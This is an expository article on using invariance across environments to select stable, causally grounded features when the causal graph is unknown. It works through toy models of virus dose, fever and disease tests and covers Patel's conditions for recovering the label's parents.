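# Causal discovery for selecting invariant features when the causal graph is unknown: what it can and cannot guarantee

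## Background: spurious correlations, causal graphs and environments

Invariant feature selection is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning for building predictors that keep working when the data change. A predictor estimates one variable, the label (written Y), from other measured variables, the features. The methods use data from several settings, such as hospitals, years or experiments, to look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. They are based on the causal idea that how a variable responds to its direct causes often stays the same when circumstances change, whereas other correlations may weaken, vanish or reverse. Given a correct diagram of causes and effects, one could mostly read off which features to use. Such a diagram is usually unavailable, so the methods must rely on other assumptions.

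### Why an accurate model can fail elsewhere

Developers usually test a model on cases held out from training. The result reliably predicts future performance only if future cases follow the same distribution as the training data, and Cho notes in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) that they rarely do. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. Some shifts are sudden. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients setting off a daily alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it.

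Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On held-back X-rays from the same two places, it reached an AUC of 0.931. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On X-rays from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai data and 1.2% in the NIH data, and a network could tell from the image alone which of the two had taken it more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

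The team then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. The model did about as well in Indiana as on its home data when the rates were equal, but a tenfold difference raised its score on home data without a matching gain in Indiana. This is fairly direct evidence that the network had been using the hospital to predict pneumonia, though the team could not rule out other differences between the sites.

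Newer models have the same weakness. In pathology, foundation models (large networks pretrained on many images) turn pictures of tissue into numerical summaries. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports a test of 20 such models on images from 34 medical centres. Several models' summaries grouped more strongly by centre than by biology. Traces of the centre are harmless by themselves, but they become a shortcut when one institution contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones, because staining or scanner marks then predict cancer. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (Grisi, 2026) describes this situation.

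An environment is a setting whose data follow their own distribution, and a spurious feature is one whose association with the label changes between environments. In the standard example, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), a network that has seen cows mostly on green pasture and camels mostly in deserts fails on a cow standing on a beach. Ordinary training does not prevent this because it minimizes average error, and, as Ye, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a background that correlates strongly with the label and is easy to learn lowers that error. Arjovsky and colleagues add that the common practice of shuffling all the data together discards the best evidence of which features are spurious. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do, the difference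 indicates that pasture is a spurious feature.

No procedure can guard against every shift. Cho argues this for a yes-or-no label by imagining a shift that leaves the inputs as they are but swaps the probabilities of yes and no for each one. The better a model has learned the first distribution, the worse it does on the second. Any guarantee therefore requires limits on how the distribution may change, and causal models are one way to state those limits.

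### Causes, effects and interventions

A structural causal model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything left out. For the label, in the notation of Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, this reads

Y := f(PA(Y), U)

where PA(Y) is the set of direct causes, U is the noise, and the noise terms of different variables are independent. The sign := marks an assignment that runs one way only. Cho illustrates it with a hand pushing a book across a desk: the force of the push and the friction determine where the book ends up, and moving the book does not change the push.

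A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and it has no cycles. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) give a medical example in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and lung cancer causes chest pain. Smokers also take more aspirin, because doctors prescribe it against heart disease, and aspirin relieves chest pain. If lung cancer is the label, smoking is its parent (a direct cause) and chest pain is its child (a direct effect). The label's descendants are its children, their children and so on, and would include a day off work because of the pain.

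Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. For example, aspirin use and lung cancer are correlated in the population because smoking increases both, but the correlation disappears among people with the same smoking history.

An intervention is a change to the mechanism that generates a variable, whether or not an experimenter makes it. For example, a hospital that adopts a new policy on prescribing aspirin intervenes on aspirin use but does not change the biology that links smoking to cancer.

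Descendants of the label can look like very good features. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) examined a widely used sepsis model on 77,582 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87 when counting all predictions up to discharge, 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than guessing, for those made before doctors had ordered any relevant test or treatment. Sepsis leads doctors to suspect it and order blood cultures and antibiotics, so both predict sepsis very well but too late. This failure came from timing, not a change of hospital, but the model was still relying on effects of the label.

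### What the graph would give, and why it is usually missing

With the graph in hand, one can check a feature set before collecting any data from the new setting. Subbaswamy and colleagues add an extra node that points at each mechanism expected to vary, here the policy on prescribing aspirin. A feature set is safe if, given those features, the graph makes the label independent of the extra node. Suppose the records include smoking. Then smoking, aspirin and chest pain together are safe, even though chest pain is an effect of the label: for a patient whose smoking and aspirin use are known, the local policy carries no further information about cancer. Now suppose the records leave smoking out. Neither aspirin nor chest pain is safe any longer, alone or together, because the proportion of smokers among aspirin takers depends on the policy. The only safe selection is the empty one. (The same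 authors go on to recover a usable predictor by other means, which again need the graph.)

All this depends on having the right causal graph. Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* why algorithms seldom find it. The number of possible graphs grows faster than exponentially, from 25 for three variables to about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Data without interventions can at best narrow these down to a class of graphs that imply the same independences. With only two variables, for example, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" fit the data equally well. Intervening separately on every variable but one would identify the graph, but this is rarely possible with patients or economies. The algorithms also assume no hidden common causes, no cycles and no effects that happen to cancel, and real problems violate most of these assumptions. The output is also hard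 to check. Of the recent papers that use real-world data, 35% use only the same dataset on proteins in cells, and its reference graph differs from study to study.

Experts can help specify the graph, but doing so by hand becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows, according to *From Guess2Graph* (2025), and both human experts and language models can be wrong about what causes what. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda and Baidya (2026) tested an expert graph covering 651 pairs of corporate actions and financial outcomes on data from 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. Conditioning on an outcome's other parents in that graph should have removed the associations that the experts had marked as not direct. For outcomes that measure flows over a quarter, most of these associations remained. With images, nobody can write down the causal relations among millions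 of pixels.

### A cause and a symptom

A model with three variables is enough to show the whole difficulty. Arjovsky and colleagues use one of the same shape with other numbers. A cause X1 affects the label, and the label affects a symptom X2:

Y = X1 + N

X2 = b·Y + M

X1 and the noises N and M are independent and normal with mean zero. X1 has variance v, and each noise has variance 1. For example, X1 could be the dose of a virus, Y the severity of the illness and X2 body temperature, each measured from its average. Sicker patients usually have higher temperatures, so b is usually positive. On a ward that gives strong fever reducers to the sickest patients, b could be negative.

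Environments differ by interventions on the cause, which change v, and on the symptom, which change b. The equation for Y is the same in every environment. Training environment A has v = 1 and b = 1, and training environment B has v = 4 and b = 0.5. The new environment, which is not used in training, has v = 1 and b = −1.

Take any predictor of the form w1·X1 + w2·X2. Substituting the two equations, its error is

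Y − w1·X1 − w2·X2 = (1 − w1 − b·w2)·X1 + (1 − b·w2)·N − w2·M

and since the three terms are independent, the mean squared error is

(1 − w1 − b·w2)²·v + (1 − b·w2)² + w2²

In A, where b = 1, setting w1 = 1 − w2 removes the first term and leaves (1 − w2)² + w2², which is smallest at w2 = ½. The best predictor is therefore (X1 + X2)/2, with an error of ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. Using X1 alone (w1 = 1, w2 = 0) gives an error of 1. Including the symptom, X2, halves the error, so anyone who had seen only A would keep it.

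In the new environment, the same predictor has an error of (1 − ½ + ½)² + (1 + ½)² + (½)² = 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. Predicting from X1 alone still gives an error of 1, and predicting the average for every patient would give an error of 2.

| Environment | v | b | Best predictor from both features | Its error | Error of (X1 + X2)/2 | Error of X1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
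| B | 4 | 0.5 | 0.8·X1 + 0.4·X2 | 0.8 | 1.06 | 1 |
| New | 1 | −1 | 0.5·X1 − 0.5·X2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

Pooling A and B in equal parts does not solve the problem. The best pooled predictor is about 0.74·X1 + 0.43·X2. Its training error is 0.67, compared with 1 for X1 alone, but its error rises to 2.73 in the new environment. Fitting A and B separately is more informative, because the best weights on the pair (X1, X2) differ between them while the best weight on X1 alone is 1 in both. The correlation between X1 and Y rises from 0.71 in A to 0.89 in B because v is larger in B, but the distribution of Y given X1 stays the same. The search methods test for this kind of stability.

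### Three questions

X1 causes the label, has a stable relation to it, and predicts it tolerably well in the new environment. A feature can easily have some of these properties without the others, so a method that finds features with one property may not find features with the others.

Stable features are not necessarily causes of the label, and could include something like a patient's shoe size. Patel proves that if nothing intervenes on the label's own equation, one can add any variable that the label does not affect to the set of the label's parents, and the set will remain stable.

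A method can use only the environments it has to check whether the selected set is stable. If A and B had differed in v but shared the same b, the pair (X1, X2) would have looked stable across them and would still have failed once b changed sign.

How well the set predicts on new data depends on how far the new environment is from the old ones. Using X1 alone gives up half of the attainable accuracy in A, which is reasonable if b may turn negative but wasteful if b changes only a little. With v = 1, the predictor learned in A is more accurate than X1 alone whenever the new b is between about 0.38 and 2.62.

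## The assumption that replaces the graph: a stable distribution of the label given some features

In the model of virus dose and fever, the distribution of severity given the dose stayed the same while everything around it changed. Methods that work without a causal graph assume that some set of features has this property, and they search the data for it. Write S for a set of features and X_S for their values. S is an invariant set if, for any two environments e and e′ and any value x that occurs in both,

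P(Y | X_S = x, E = e) = P(Y | X_S = x, E = e′)

Put differently, Y is independent of E given X_S. For a doctor who already knows the features in S, the name of the hospital carries no further information about the label. (Patel proves that the two statements are equivalent when the environments cover the same feature values.) Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give a third form, in which one function g and one noise distribution produce the label everywhere:

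Y = g(X_S, ε), with ε independent of X_S

The features in S need not be causes of Y, even though this equation has the form of a structural equation for Y. One can write any stable conditional distribution this way by feeding uniform random numbers into its quantile function. Peters and colleagues deliberately state their assumption without the word "causality" and prove the link to causes separately.

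In the earlier model, with training environments A and B, only one of the four possible feature sets is invariant:

| Feature set | Y given the set, in A | Y given the set, in B | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | mean 0, variance 2 | mean 0, variance 5 | No |
| X1 | mean X1, variance 1 | mean X1, variance 1 | Yes |
| X2 | mean 0.67·X2, variance 0.67 | mean 1.11·X2, variance 2.22 | No |
| X1 and X2 | mean 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, variance 0.5 | mean 0.8·X1 + 0.4·X2, variance 0.8 | No |

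Which sets of features pass depends on the environments. With data from A alone, every set would pass, including the empty one, and each further environment can only rule sets out.

Peters and colleagues show the same pattern in measurements of yeast genes, some taken under normal conditions and some after researchers knocked out other genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, clearly varies more in the knockout data, so the empty set of features fails. They find no significant difference between the two kinds of data once they condition on the activity of a second gene, YPL273W. The difference remains for other pairs of genes.

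### Covariate shift and a weaker demand

Older work on distribution shift usually makes a stronger assumption, called covariate shift, that P(Y | X) stays the same for all the features taken together, though the distribution of the features may change. A developer with unlabelled cases from the new environment can then reweight the training cases to resemble them. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2018) assumes this stability only for some subset S of the features. Covariate shift is the special case in which S contains every feature. In the table, covariate shift fails for X1 and X2 together but holds for X1 alone, so reweighting would still be legitimate if the developer applied it to X1 only.

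*Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) points out that covariate shift carries an implicit causal assumption, that the environment does not act directly on any feature the label causes. The assumption fails, for example, when illness severity is predicted from temperature and some wards give strong fever reducers while others give none. A temperature of 38 °C then indicates a sicker patient on a ward that gives them, so the prediction also has to take the ward into account.

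One can instead assume only that the mean of Y given X_S is the same in every environment. For a binary label, this is equivalent to assuming that the whole distribution is the same, because the mean determines the distribution. For a numerical label it is strictly weaker, as Patel notes, because the mean can be the same across environments while the spread differs. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which learns a representation of the features instead of selecting among them, is based on this weaker condition.

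### Why the parents should form an invariant set

Without a graph, one still needs a reason to think that an invariant set exists. The usual reason is that the label's parents should form one. If Y := f(PA(Y), U) and the parents are held at some value x, only U is still random, so Y has the distribution of f(x, U). If f and the distribution of U are the same in every environment, and U is independent of the parents, then the distribution of Y given x is also the same in every environment. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear and nonlinear models. The result allows drastic interventions on the other variables, including ones that change the causal relationships among them.

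To apply the argument to a real dataset, one has to grant five premises:

- No environment changes the mechanism of the label, meaning f or the distribution of U.
- No hidden variable affects both the label and its parents.
- The data include every parent.
- The environment is not itself an effect of the label.
- The environments overlap in their feature values.

Any one of these can fail while the rest hold.

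X1 stops being invariant if the mechanism that produces Y changes. Suppose one ward starts using an antiviral drug that halves the harm done by each unit of virus, so that Y = 0.5·X1 + N there. The slope of severity on dose is then 0.5 on that ward and 1 elsewhere. Changing the meaning of the label has the same effect. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on chest X-rays, which doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

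One can sometimes rule this out. A biologist, for example, knows which genes the laboratory knocked out. Where one can't, Peters and colleagues suggest assuming that the mechanism changed in at most a few environments, without specifying which, and accepting a set of features if it is stable across all the others. This requires many environments, because with two environments and one possible exception, every set passes.

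**A hidden common cause.** Let X1 be the dose of a drug, Y the patient's fatigue, and H the severity of the illness, which nobody recorded. Sicker patients get higher doses, and both the drug and the illness cause fatigue:

X1 = H + s·M

Y = X1 + H + N

H, M and N are independent with variance 1, and s measures how much doses vary for reasons unrelated to the illness. Environments differ only in s. The slope from regressing Y on X1 is

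Cov(X1, Y) / Var(X1) = 1 + 1/(1 + s²)

which is 1.5 when s² = 1 and 1.2 when s² = 4. The drug's effect is 1 in both places and nothing has touched the equation for fatigue, yet the dose is not an invariant set. Neither is the empty set, because the variance of Y rises from 6 to 9. No invariant set exists here at all.

A weaker form of stability remains. The difference Y − X1 equals H + N, which has the same distribution in both environments, and no slope on X1 other than 1 gives a difference with this property. Peters and colleagues turn this into a test that allows hidden causes, provided the environments do not differ in the hidden variable. The test takes a lot of computation, because ordinary regression no longer finds the right slope, and for general interventions a brute-force search over candidate slopes grows exponentially with the number of features. The causal slope also predicts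 less accurately than the best slope for each environment, with a mean squared error of 2 in both rather than 1.5 and 1.8.

An unrecorded parent of the label does no harm if it is independent of the recorded parents and has the same distribution everywhere, because we can treat it as part of the noise. If its distribution changes, the distribution of the label given the recorded parents can change too. Suppose Y = X1 + W + N, where N is noise with mean 0 and W is an unrecorded risk factor, independent of X1, that averages 0 at one hospital and 2 at another. The average label given X1 is then X1 at the first hospital and X1 + 2 at the second.

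This is probably the premise that fails most often. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) say that one can rarely claim to have measured all the causes of a label. They re-examined data from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), which used expert knowledge to classify the features of 16 prediction tasks as causal or not. In three of the datasets, many of the features classified as causal were among those whose relation to the label changed most between environments. Examples were place of birth and race when the label was income, and age when the label was public health insurance.

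Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or there were unmeasured confounders. Another explanation is possible because their plots show a separate shift for each feature, while the argument above concerns the complete set of parents. A true parent can look unstable by itself because another parent, also in the data, has changed.

A true cause can look unstable if the environments depend on the label. In the earlier example, Y = X1 + N, suppose a hospital sends patients with severity Y above 0 to one ward and everyone else to another. Among patients with X1 = 0, average severity is about 0.8 on the first ward and −0.8 on the second, although the same biology produced both. Peters and colleagues allow environments defined by anything that the label does not affect, such as a variable fixed before the label arose, but not by the label, its descendants or a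 hidden common cause.

Some methods deliberately break this rule by using the label to divide a single dataset into environments. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, applied one of them to sentence pairs labeled by how the two sentences are logically related. In one of the two resulting groups, label 0 was 2.87 times as common as label 1, and in the other it was 0.17 times as common. Chen and colleagues prove that, with such an imbalance, a predictor that is stable across the groups must depend on the spurious features if those features are effects of the label and the groups depend only on those features and the label.

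A set of features can meet the definition of invariance only because its values don't overlap between environments. If a children's hospital and an adult hospital have no patients of the same age, then age counts as invariant, and so does any set containing age, because the definition compares distributions only at shared values. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues could recognize the hospital from the X-ray. Given a mark that identifies the hospital, the label is trivially independent of the hospital, so the mark counts as an invariant set even though it is the feature to avoid.

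Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the relation is linear, which makes it possible to extend a line fitted to children and compare it with one fitted to adults. But if the relation is curved, the comparison makes the opposite error and rejects the true parent. Suppose Y = X1² plus noise, with X1 uniform between 0 and 1 in one environment and between 1 and 2 in the other. The best-fitting lines have slopes of 1 and 3, so a linear test would reject X1.

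### When the label causes the features

Doctors mostly infer a disease from the symptoms it causes. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) calls predicting causes from effects anticausal, and contrasts it with predicting effects from causes. In the anticausal case, P(Y | X) is usually not the stable quantity.

A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is positive for 90% of people with the disease and negative for 90% of people without it. If 500 of 1,000 people tested are ill, the test is positive for 450 of the ill people and 50 of the healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has a 90% chance of being ill. If only 100 of the 1,000 are ill, the test is positive for 90 of the ill people and 90 of the healthy ones, so that chance is 50%. P(Y | X), the distribution of disease status given the test result, differs greatly between the two groups even though P(X | Y), the distribution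 of the result given disease status, is the same.

Statisticians call this label shift, meaning that P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of the flu season, when pneumonia surges. A patient with the same symptoms is then more likely to have pneumonia, though pneumonia causes those symptoms in the same way as before. Label shift and covariate shift can both hold in special cases, such as when the features completely determine the label (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). For example, if a diagnostic test never errs, a positive result implies disease no matter how common the disease is.

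Under label shift, a predictor is fairly easy to repair. If a share p of the new population is ill, the share of positive tests is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). A clinic that sees 18% positive results can solve for p = 0.1 without any confirmed diagnoses, and Bayes' rule then gives the correct 50% probability that a patient who tests positive is ill. This works only if the test's error rates stay the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) likewise says that if only the prevalence changes, the old model of the symptoms remains usable, but if the way the disease produces a symptom changes, that symptom is no use for detecting the disease. It adds that real shifts often involve both changes.

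Searching for an invariant set is therefore a somewhat crude approach to anticausal problems, because it would discard the test above when the test needs only a correction for prevalence. The search can keep the test if the data include whatever changed the prevalence. Suppose 50% of old people and 10% of young people have the disease, and hospitals differ only in the ages of their patients. At a hospital where half the patients are old, a patient who tests positive has a 79% chance of having the disease. At one where a tenth are old, the chance is 59%. Once age is in the feature set, the chance after a positive test is 90% for an old patient and 50% for a young one at both hospitals.

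*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) proves the general result. Let V be the variable whose distribution shifts, here age. Bayes' rule gives

P(Y | X, V) = P(X | Y, V) · P(Y | V) / P(X | V)

If both factors in the numerator are stable, so is the denominator, which is their product summed over the values of Y, and therefore P(Y | X, V) is stable too. P(Y | X) generally is not, because it averages over V. Adding age as a feature doesn't help if the disease becomes more common within an age group, since P(Y | V) then changes. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) discusses shifts of this kind, in which the frequency of the disease at a given age changes but its symptoms at that age stay the same.

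The direction of causation also matters for adapting a model to new inputs. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) argues that methods based on covariate shift should work better on language tasks where the text causes the label than on those where the label causes the text.

### Stable so far and stable next time

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues state two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The first is that P(Y | X_S) is the same in all the training environments, and the second is that it will also be the same in the new environment. Testing the first requires labelled data only from the training environments, while testing the second requires labels from the new one. They call the second assumption strong, and believe that nothing useful about performance in an unseen environment follows without something like it.

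The gap matters most when several sets pass. If all the training wards treated fever in the same way, both the dose alone and the dose with temperature would pass. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues choose the passing set with the smallest error on held-out training data. Here that is the dose with temperature. Whether this is a good choice depends on how the new ward treats fever, which no amount of data from the old wards can show. A nurse from the new ward could tell us, but we would then know part of the graph.

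How much the gap matters depends on the goal. Peters and colleagues need stability only across the environments in the data to prove their bound on the risk of reporting false causes. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also need it in the new environment to prove their worst-case guarantee for prediction. With a few labelled cases from the new environment, one can test for stability there too, but having those labels also makes the problem easier.

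### Do mechanisms really stay the same?

The case for expecting stability in an unseen environment rests on modularity, also called autonomy, which means that changing the mechanism of one variable leaves the mechanisms of the others unchanged. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' intuition is that a causal mechanism is a property of the physical world and does not depend on what one feeds into it. Some writers go further and include modularity in the definition of causation. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) reports a version in which a set of variables causes Y if and only if the distribution of Y given that set stays the same under every intervention except those on Y. Read literally, this is too strong, because adding an irrelevant feature to the parents also leaves the distribution stable, as Patel shows.

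The philosopher Nancy Cartwright rejects the idea that all causal systems are modular. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) discusses the version in which every effect has a cause of its own, through which one could change that effect without disturbing anything else. Her counterexample is a toaster in which moving a lever raises the rack and also breaks the circuit. The lever causes the rack to move, but because the rack is bolted to the lever, nothing in a working toaster moves the rack alone. She adds that if all causal systems were modular, it would seem impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse.

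Daniel Hausman, one of the philosophers Cartwright criticizes, replies that the full cause of an effect includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances, and that two effects will rarely share all of these. The bolt helps to move the rack but does not help to break the circuit. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what gives the toaster its causal laws, and is not one of the causes at work inside it. She adds that disturbances often destroy the relation between cause and effect instead of slightly raising or lowering the effect. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, defends modularity on the ground that claims about what would have happened are ambiguous without it. Cartwright answers that any rule that always gives a yes or a no would remove the ambiguity, and that Pearl's is only one such rule.

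Cartwright seems right that modularity is not universal, but feature selection doesn't require it to be. In every intact toaster of this design, the position of the rack given the position of the lever is stable, whether or not anyone could move the rack separately. That stability doesn't extend to toasters of a different design. Her claim that causal relations hold over a narrower range of circumstances than people suppose is therefore more worrying for feature selection. Nastl and Hardt take up this claim, using class sizes as an example. Smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. They think such variation is usual, and that the assumptions behind causal prediction are unlikely to hold in the kind of tabular data they studied.

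A defender of modularity can reply that the analysis has left out a causal parent of test scores. For example, if smaller classes help only where there are enough experienced teachers, the mechanism might be identical in both states once teachers' experience is among its inputs. This may well be true, and modularity would then hold. But it does little to help someone whose data include class sizes and test scores but nothing about the teachers, because the relation they can measure still differs between the states.

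The reply is also weaker where mechanisms respond to the intervention itself. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) treats modularity as an approximation that fails when parts of a system adapt to a change made elsewhere. It also states the usually implicit assumption that a mechanism may depend on the values of its inputs but not on their average or spread. Grading on a curve violates this assumption because the mark for a given exam score depends on how the rest of the class did. Raising everyone's score therefore changes the relation between score and mark, even if the teacher's rule stays the same.

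The Lucas critique in economics is that people adapt their behaviour when policy changes, so relations measured under the old policy may not hold under the new one. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) discusses it alongside the philosopher James Woodward's view that invariance comes in degrees. On this view, a relation can hold under some changes but not others, without being a law of nature or an accident. This fits the definition of an invariant set, which always refers to a particular collection of environments. Cognitive mechanisms also adapt, but not necessarily quickly, so a relation that drifts over months could still be stable across the sessions of a single experiment.

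## Parents, Markov boundary, invariant sets and stable blanket: four targets that differ

A search for stable features can turn up several sets that pass, and they may differ in what they reveal about causes and in how well they predict. To compare them, we can extend the model of virus dose and fever with four more features:

dose = m·exposure + noise

Y = dose + noise

marker = Y + arthritis + noise

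temperature = b·Y + time of day + noise

Y is still the severity of the illness. Exposure is contact with infected people, and the marker is a substance in the blood that rises with both the illness and arthritis. Body temperature also varies with the time of day. Exposure, arthritis, time of day and the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and, to begin with, variance 1. Wards differ in how much exposure varies, in m (because some use masks) and in b (because some treat fever), but they all measure the marker the same way.

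In the causal graph, exposure is a grandparent of the label and dose is its parent. The marker is a child whose mechanism never shifts, and temperature is a child whose mechanism does. Arthritis is the marker's other parent, and time of day is temperature's other parent. A method could aim for any of four things:

- The parents are the direct causes of the label, here only dose.
- The Markov boundary is the smallest set that makes all other features redundant for predicting the label within one distribution. In a graph without hidden variables, it consists of the label's parents, its children and the children's other parents. Arthritis belongs to it because a high marker is weaker evidence of severe illness in a patient with arthritis, although arthritis alone carries no information about severity.
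- An invariant set is any set given which the label has the same distribution in every environment.
- The stable blanket leaves out the children whose mechanisms shift, along with everything downstream of them, and is the smallest set that makes the remaining features redundant. (Its name comes from "Markov blanket", which many authors use for the Markov boundary.)

| Feature | Parents | Markov boundary | Stable blanket | Invariant sets |
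|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | no | no | no | optional |
| Dose | yes | yes | yes | required |
| Marker | no | yes | yes | optional |
| Arthritis | no | yes | yes | optional |
| Temperature | no | yes | no | never |
| Time of day | no | yes | no | optional |

Suppose we learn the best predictor from each set on a ward with m = b = 1, then use it on a ward where b = −1. The mean squared errors are:

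| Target | Error at b = 1 | Error at b = −1 | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 1 | 1 | Choosing what to intervene on; predicting when any mechanism except the label's own may shift |
| Markov boundary | 0.33 | 2.11 | Predicting when nothing shifts |
| Stable blanket | 0.5 | 0.5 | Predicting when some mechanisms shift and others can be relied on |
| Other invariant sets | 0.5 to 1 | Same as at b = 1 | Serving as candidates in a search |

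### Why there are many invariant sets

The six features form 64 possible sets, and 16 of them are invariant. Each invariant set contains dose, leaves out temperature, and can include any combination of the other four features.

Most of this freedom comes from the fact, mentioned earlier, that adding variables the label does not affect to its parents keeps the set invariant. The reason is that once we know the parents, the label is independent of every such variable. So if Z is a non-descendant of the label,

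P(Y | PA(Y), Z) = P(Y | PA(Y))

The right-hand side is the same in every environment as long as no environment changes the label's own mechanism, so the left-hand side is too. Adding time of day to dose therefore keeps the set invariant but doesn't improve prediction.

The argument works only if the set contains all the parents. Suppose wards differ only in how long they isolate patients, and patients with a higher dose stay in isolation longer. The empty set passes, because severity has the same distribution on every ward. Isolation time alone fails, because a long stay indicates a high dose on one ward but not on another. Isolation time together with dose passes. Patel points out that this can make a search go wrong if it adds or removes one feature at a time.

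### When the parents are the smallest invariant set

Patel asks what the environments must be like for invariance to single out the parents. Besides assuming that no environment changes the label's mechanism, the analysis imposes two conditions:

- Descendant activation: for every feature set that contains a descendant of the label, the distribution of the label given that set differs between at least two environments.
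- Parent activation: the same holds for every feature set that lacks at least one parent.

Write DE(Y) for the descendants of the label. Under these conditions, a set S is invariant if and only if

PA(Y) ⊆ S and S ∩ DE(Y) = ∅

In words, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents and no descendant. The parents are then the unique smallest invariant set and the intersection of all invariant sets. Our wards do not meet the first condition, because nothing shifts the marker. If the wards also used different test kits for the marker, only 8 of the 16 invariant sets would remain invariant, namely dose with any combination of exposure, arthritis and time of day.

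The proof is short because each condition directly excludes one kind of set, and the remaining sets pass by the argument above. In a sense, the conditions assume most of the conclusion. The theorem is still useful because it separates two requirements that people often merge into a vague call for "diverse" environments, and a real collection of environments can easily meet one but not the other.

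Patel also suggests how environments could meet each condition. For each descendant, it is enough that some environment changes a mechanism on a directed path from the label to it. For parents, some environment should shift each parent's distribution given the other parents, and the effect on the label must not cancel out. The suggestion for parents doesn't quite work if the data include indirect causes. If wards differ in exposure but all use the same masks, the distribution of dose shifts between wards. Exposure alone is still an invariant set, because patients with the same exposure have the same distribution of doses in every ward. Dose alone is also invariant, so there are two smallest invariant sets with no feature in common.

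*Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) shows that, under faithfulness, a parent of the label is in every invariant set exactly when the environment changes it directly or it directly causes another ancestor of the label that the environment changes directly. With identical masks, dose meets neither condition. The paper proposes instead taking the union of all the smallest invariant sets, meaning those from which no feature can be dropped. It proves that this union is itself invariant and contains only direct or indirect causes of the label. Here the union would be exposure and dose, which is less specific than the parents but much more informative than an empty list.

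Patel checked the theorem on eight random simulated models that met both conditions by design. Each had eight features, including three parents and three children of the label. With n = 1,000, the test accepted the parents in every model and rejected every strict subset of them. It also rejected every descendant tested alone and accepted every set formed by adding one non-descendant to the parents, as the theorem predicts. But to return exactly the parents, a search for the smallest passing set has to accept them and reject several dozen smaller sets in the same model. All of these decisions were correct in six of the eight models with n = 1,000, and in three with n = 500. The check also made descendants fairly easy to detect. They are much harder for Patel's test to detect when the set includes all the parents.

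Another simulation, with 1,000 features and four parents, deliberately violated parent activation. Patel measured the overlap between the true parents and the features common to all passing sets as the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. The average overlap was 0.41 when every altered environment shifted all the parents, 0.15 when each parent shifted in only one environment, and 0.03 when no parent shifted. The method mostly returned no features rather than wrong ones, which is preferable.

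Shifting every parent does not always help. If the label's response to its parents levels off, a large shift in one parent can push the response into the flat region, where changes in the other parents hardly affect the label. A set that omits those other parents may then look invariant.

### The two conditions in the cause-and-symptom model

Patel's simulations always shifted the label's children, so they do not show what happens when descendant activation fails. The original two-feature model, Y = X1 + N and X2 = b·Y + M, is enough to show both failures. As before, v is the variance of the cause X1, and b is the effect of the label on the symptom X2.

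| What differs between training environments | Sets that pass | Smallest | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| v only | {X1}, {X1, X2} | {X1} | {X1, X2} |
| b only | empty set, {X1} | empty set | {X1} |
| Both | {X1} | {X1} | {X1} |

If only v differs, descendant activation fails and the pair passes too. Someone looking for causes can still get the right answer by taking the smallest set, but someone looking for accuracy will keep the symptom.

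If only b differs, parent activation fails. The severity of the illness then has the same distribution in every environment, so the empty set passes and invariance gives no reason to include X1. As with the other failure, only one of the two goals suffers. The search for causes finds nothing, but choosing the most accurate passing set still selects X1 and gives a predictor that keeps working when b changes.

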